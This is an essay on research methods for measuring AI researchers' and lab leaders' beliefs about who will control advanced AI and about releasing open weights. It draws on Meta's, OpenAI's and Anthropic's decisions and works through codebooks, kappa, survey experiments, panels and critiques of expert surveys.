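Different details of the October release point to different motives. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, and said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework. That work makes most sense if Meta cared about misuse, or at least about the blame for it. Lambert (2026) reported in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the licence requires companies making more than $20 million a month to get a separate agreement with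 Meta. This requirement makes more sense as a business decision, since a large company can pay more than a small one but isn't obviously more likely to misuse a model.

Lambert also ranked Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Releasing it therefore added little danger and gave up little revenue, so the choice of model doesn't separate the two motives. Meta's decision about a harmless but very profitable model, or a dangerous one that nobody would pay for, would be a better test. Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them. If the board ever blocks a release that managers wanted for commercial reasons, that would be fairly strong evidence that risk matters on its own.

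European law doesn't explain much of the pattern. The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some of its documentation rules, but not if it classes them as posing systemic risk, so a lab gains little by opening its strongest model. Lambert doubts that Muse Spark Open counts as open source, since its licence restricts how people may use it.

Meta is one company with an unusually powerful founder, and his statements don't show what its researchers thought. Even surveys of its staff before and after the change would be hard to interpret, because Meta had hired a new team and average opinion could have changed without anyone changing their mind.

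### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's turn to secrecy may likewise reflect a belief that openness is unwise, a commercial interest in keeping its models private, or both. It published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, but kept those of GPT-3 and later flagship models. Sutskever later predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also notes that labs became secretive at about the time their models became worth money.

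In the founders' emails, Sutskever argued in January 2016 that OpenAI should eventually become closed. OpenAI had nothing to sell then, so he can't have invented the argument to protect a product. The early date makes it more likely that he was sincere, but it doesn't establish that his belief caused the decision, because OpenAI could have ignored his argument if openness had remained good for business.

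People who support something that would cost their employer money provide clearer evidence that belief drives the choice. Amodei opposed restricting American businesses' use of Chinese models, although he acknowledged that a restriction would protect companies like his from competition. He may have had other interests, such as Anthropic's reputation or avoiding accusations of regulatory capture, but financially motivated reasoning would have led him to support the restriction.

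### Measuring a belief that nobody has stated

Cases like these rely on inferring someone's beliefs from what they happened to say. Interviewers can do better, but only if their questions don't suggest the answer. "Are you worried about a few companies controlling AI?" suggests both a danger and who is responsible for it, and most people will agree that it's at least somewhat worrying. A better opening is "Ten years from now, who do you think will decide how people use the most capable AI systems, if anyone does?" The interviewer can then ask how that would come about, what would be good or bad about it, and finally which measures the person supports. If the question about measures came first, people might supply a belief to justify their choice.

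Analysing the answers requires a *codebook*, a set of written rules for sorting them. It should have separate entries for what a person predicts, fears and supports, and allow "not stated" for each. Washington Examiner, Axios and Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, quoted some of Zuckerberg's statements from July and August 2026. Under the codebook, they might be sorted as follows.

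| Statement, in summary | Prediction | Fear | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is who will have access to superintelligence, not whether it will exist | Superintelligence will exist | Not stated | Not stated |
| Centralisation worries him more than other risks | Not stated | Concentration of power | Not stated |
| If labs that build for institutions lead, power will favour institutions | Conditional on who leads | Concentration of power | Not stated |
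| Delaying American releases by even a month could endanger American leadership | Conditional on the policy | Foreign labs getting ahead | No policies that delay releases |
| Putting AI in everybody's hands gives people power and provides checks and balances | Conditional on wide access | Not stated | Wide access |

Zuckerberg doesn't say in any of these statements who he expects to end up in control. If a codebook has only one entry for "theory of control", a coder might record the outcome he fears as the one he expects.

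At least two people should apply the codebook independently, preferably to transcripts with names and employers removed. A coder who knows that a speaker works for Meta may find a belief in openness where there isn't one. Analysts then check how often the coders agree, correcting for chance agreement. The usual statistic for two coders is *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

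Suppose two coders read 40 interviews and decide whether each person predicts inevitable diffusion.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Coder A: no** | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| **Total** | 10 | 30 | 40 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 interviews, or 80%, but they would agree on 62.5% by chance. Each says "yes" a quarter of the time, so by chance both would say "yes" in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of interviews and "no" in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%.

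kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

Conventions vary, but many researchers would want a kappa of at least 0.6 or 0.7 before relying on the results. These coders agreed on only six of the 14 people whom at least one of them counted as believers. They should discuss the disagreements, rewrite the rule and test it on new interviews. A high kappa wouldn't prove the coders right, since both could make the same mistake.

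Public statements need extra care because they are meant to persuade. Fortune (2026) described Zuckerberg's August essay as part of a coordinated media campaign, in which he also urged Washington to remove hurdles for American open models. PPC Land found no mention of advertising, which pays for most of what Meta does, in the essay's 6,542 words. An analyst who coded only the essay would learn what argument Meta wanted politicians to hear, but not how much its business model mattered.

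The safest approach is to record each statement's audience and its author's interest, and to analyse public statements separately from confidential interviews. Private documents from the same period, such as the OpenAI founders' emails, are a useful check. The order of events also matters. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes Zuckerberg as saying Meta would resume releasing some open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". That explains the timing by how Meta was organised, not by who will control AI.

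### Why signatories alone can't show a correlation

Open letters list only people who backed them, so there is nobody to compare the signers with. This limits their use as a source, even though they provide many names and sometimes comments, as "Pacing the Frontier" did.

Suppose 400 people sign a letter that asks for a shared brake, and 300 of them believe that no one controls the AI race. How strongly this suggests that the belief leads people to sign depends on how many of the non-signers share it, as two invented populations of 1,000 researchers show.

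| | Believers in the population | Others in the population | Believers who sign | Others who sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matters a lot | 500 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) |
| Belief makes no difference | 750 | 250 | 300 (40%) | 100 (40%) |

The list of signatories is the same whether the belief drives the choice or the employer drives both, so no analysis of the list can show which is true. The phi coefficient is also undefined for a group in which everyone gave the same answer.

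Signatories can still help answer other questions, such as whom they would trust to operate the brake, but correlations among them can mislead. If some people sign because they fear a race and others because they distrust their employer, the two attitudes may be negatively correlated among signatories even if they're unrelated among researchers in general. A survey can avoid this problem by sampling randomly from everyone the organisers could have asked, including those who declined or never replied.

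### An experiment on who holds the model

A survey experiment would get around much of this, because the researcher running it decides at random what each respondent reads about who is in control. Every respondent would read about the same model, say one that can find and exploit flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids. The holder would vary:

- a founder who controls most of the company's votes
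- a company whose independent board can block a release
- a national government
- five rival labs, each with its own version

Respondents would then choose whether the holder should publish the weights, withhold them, or transfer the model to another body. The last option refers to "another body" rather than "the government" because the government may already hold the model. Respondents could name the body they meant.

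If beliefs about control affect choices, staff at the same company should answer differently depending on which holder they read about. If only the employer matters, their answers should be much the same. Suppose 70% of staff at open companies would publish when the holder is an unchecked founder and 50% when a board can block the release, while at closed companies the figures are 30% and 10%. Answers would then differ by 20 points between holders and by 40 points between employers. The 20-point difference would be fairly good evidence that who is in control affects the choice, because people were randomly assigned a holder to read about. The 40-point difference would have several possible explanations, because people were not randomly assigned to their jobs.

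A second randomly assigned detail could test self-interest more directly. Half the respondents would read that publication would increase their employer's sales, and the other half that it would reduce them. If this detail changes their answers more than the identity of the holder does, people should be more suspicious of the reasons labs give in public.

Earlier studies have already used the parts of this design. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked members of the public to compare proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether government authorities or technology firms would be responsible, whether the aim was safety or innovation, and whether the rules were national or international. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) used scenarios about welfare, taxes and bail to test whether warnings about depending on AI, or about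 being unable to assess or contest its decisions, reduced people's sense of control. Giving each person several scenarios provides more answers without recruiting more people, which helps when the participants are busy AI researchers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), roughly 250 AI researchers rated each proposal for what governments and developers should do about AI with subjective experience, so recruiting enough of them seems feasible.

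An experimenter would also have to check whether changing who holds the model affects answers in other ways. Respondents may assume that a government guards a model better than a start-up does, and choose to withhold the model for that reason. The survey could state the same chance of theft in every version, or ask people to estimate it afterwards. People told that a government holds the model might also skip the question more often. It would be useful to preregister the analysis, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019, and to compare how often each group skips the question or answers "don't know", as they did for their experimental questions.

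The experiment can show that people would choose differently if they believed someone else was in control, but it can't show where their actual beliefs come from, which is a large limitation. People may also give more principled answers about an imaginary company than about their own.

### Following people from job to job

Only a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, could show how beliefs change in real careers. Each year, respondents would report who they expect to control AI, which safety measures they support, how dangerous they think AI is, and where they work. The analysis would compare people who change employers with colleagues who stay.

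Suppose support for open weights rises from 20% to 50% among people who move from a closed company to an open one, and from 20% to 30% among those who stay at the closed one. General trends in the field would probably account for ten of the movers' 30 points, leaving 20 linked to the move. If this extra support had already appeared in the last survey before the movers resigned, they probably moved because they had changed their minds. If it appeared only a year after they arrived, their new employer or colleagues are the more likely cause.

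A company that reverses its policy would be even more informative, because its staff wouldn't have chosen the change. If a panel had included Meta's researchers since 2024, its data could have been used to compare those who stayed with those who joined later.

The panel would need to ask about shares as well as salaries. Someone who leaves OpenAI for a university may keep stock worth more than a professor earns in a lifetime, so changing jobs doesn't always end a financial interest. Confidentiality would also be difficult, because few people move between frontier labs in any year and a former colleague could identify many of them from their job history alone. The organisers might have to publish only broad results and withhold individual answers, even from researchers who want to check the work.

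### Criticisms of expert surveys

Some researchers object to surveys of this kind altogether. The best-known target is a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which half the respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the objections.

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take its survey, and 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, some of which told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI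 Impacts had received money from effective altruist funders who had also supported campaigns about existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She said her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. Her team had also invited more people, from more conferences, than in earlier years.

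Grace's reply about the value of asking is convincing, but it doesn't address the complaint about framing. A survey of theories of control could easily repeat the problem if it included the question "Who will control superintelligence?", which assumes that superintelligence will exist and that somebody will control it. Respondents should be able to answer that nobody will control it or that it won't exist. The organisers could also word the questions differently for two random halves of the sample and report how much the answers differ. And they could recruit people who disagree about AI to write the questions together, which would reassure critics more than defending the funders would.

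Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were carefully analysing risk. This is a serious objection to using their answers as evidence about AI, but it matters much less for learning about the researchers, because even a careless forecast can influence what someone decides to publish.

The wording may also suit some countries better than others. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. They found that 38 did not report getting feedback from participants while designing the questions, and that such surveys tend to build in Western assumptions. The same criticism applies to surveys of experts. A question about whether companies or the government will control AI assumes that the two are clearly separate, which a researcher in Beijing might find odd. Testing the questions on researchers in several countries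 would catch at least the worst of these problems.

Non-response is harder to fix. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer such emails from strangers. She suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply, and noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. A skewed sample is a serious problem for estimating what share of researchers hold a belief. It is less serious in an experiment, because those who reply are still randomly assigned to comparable groups, though researchers who didn't reply might react differently. It could badly distort a comparison between employers if staff who disagree with company policy are the most afraid to answer.
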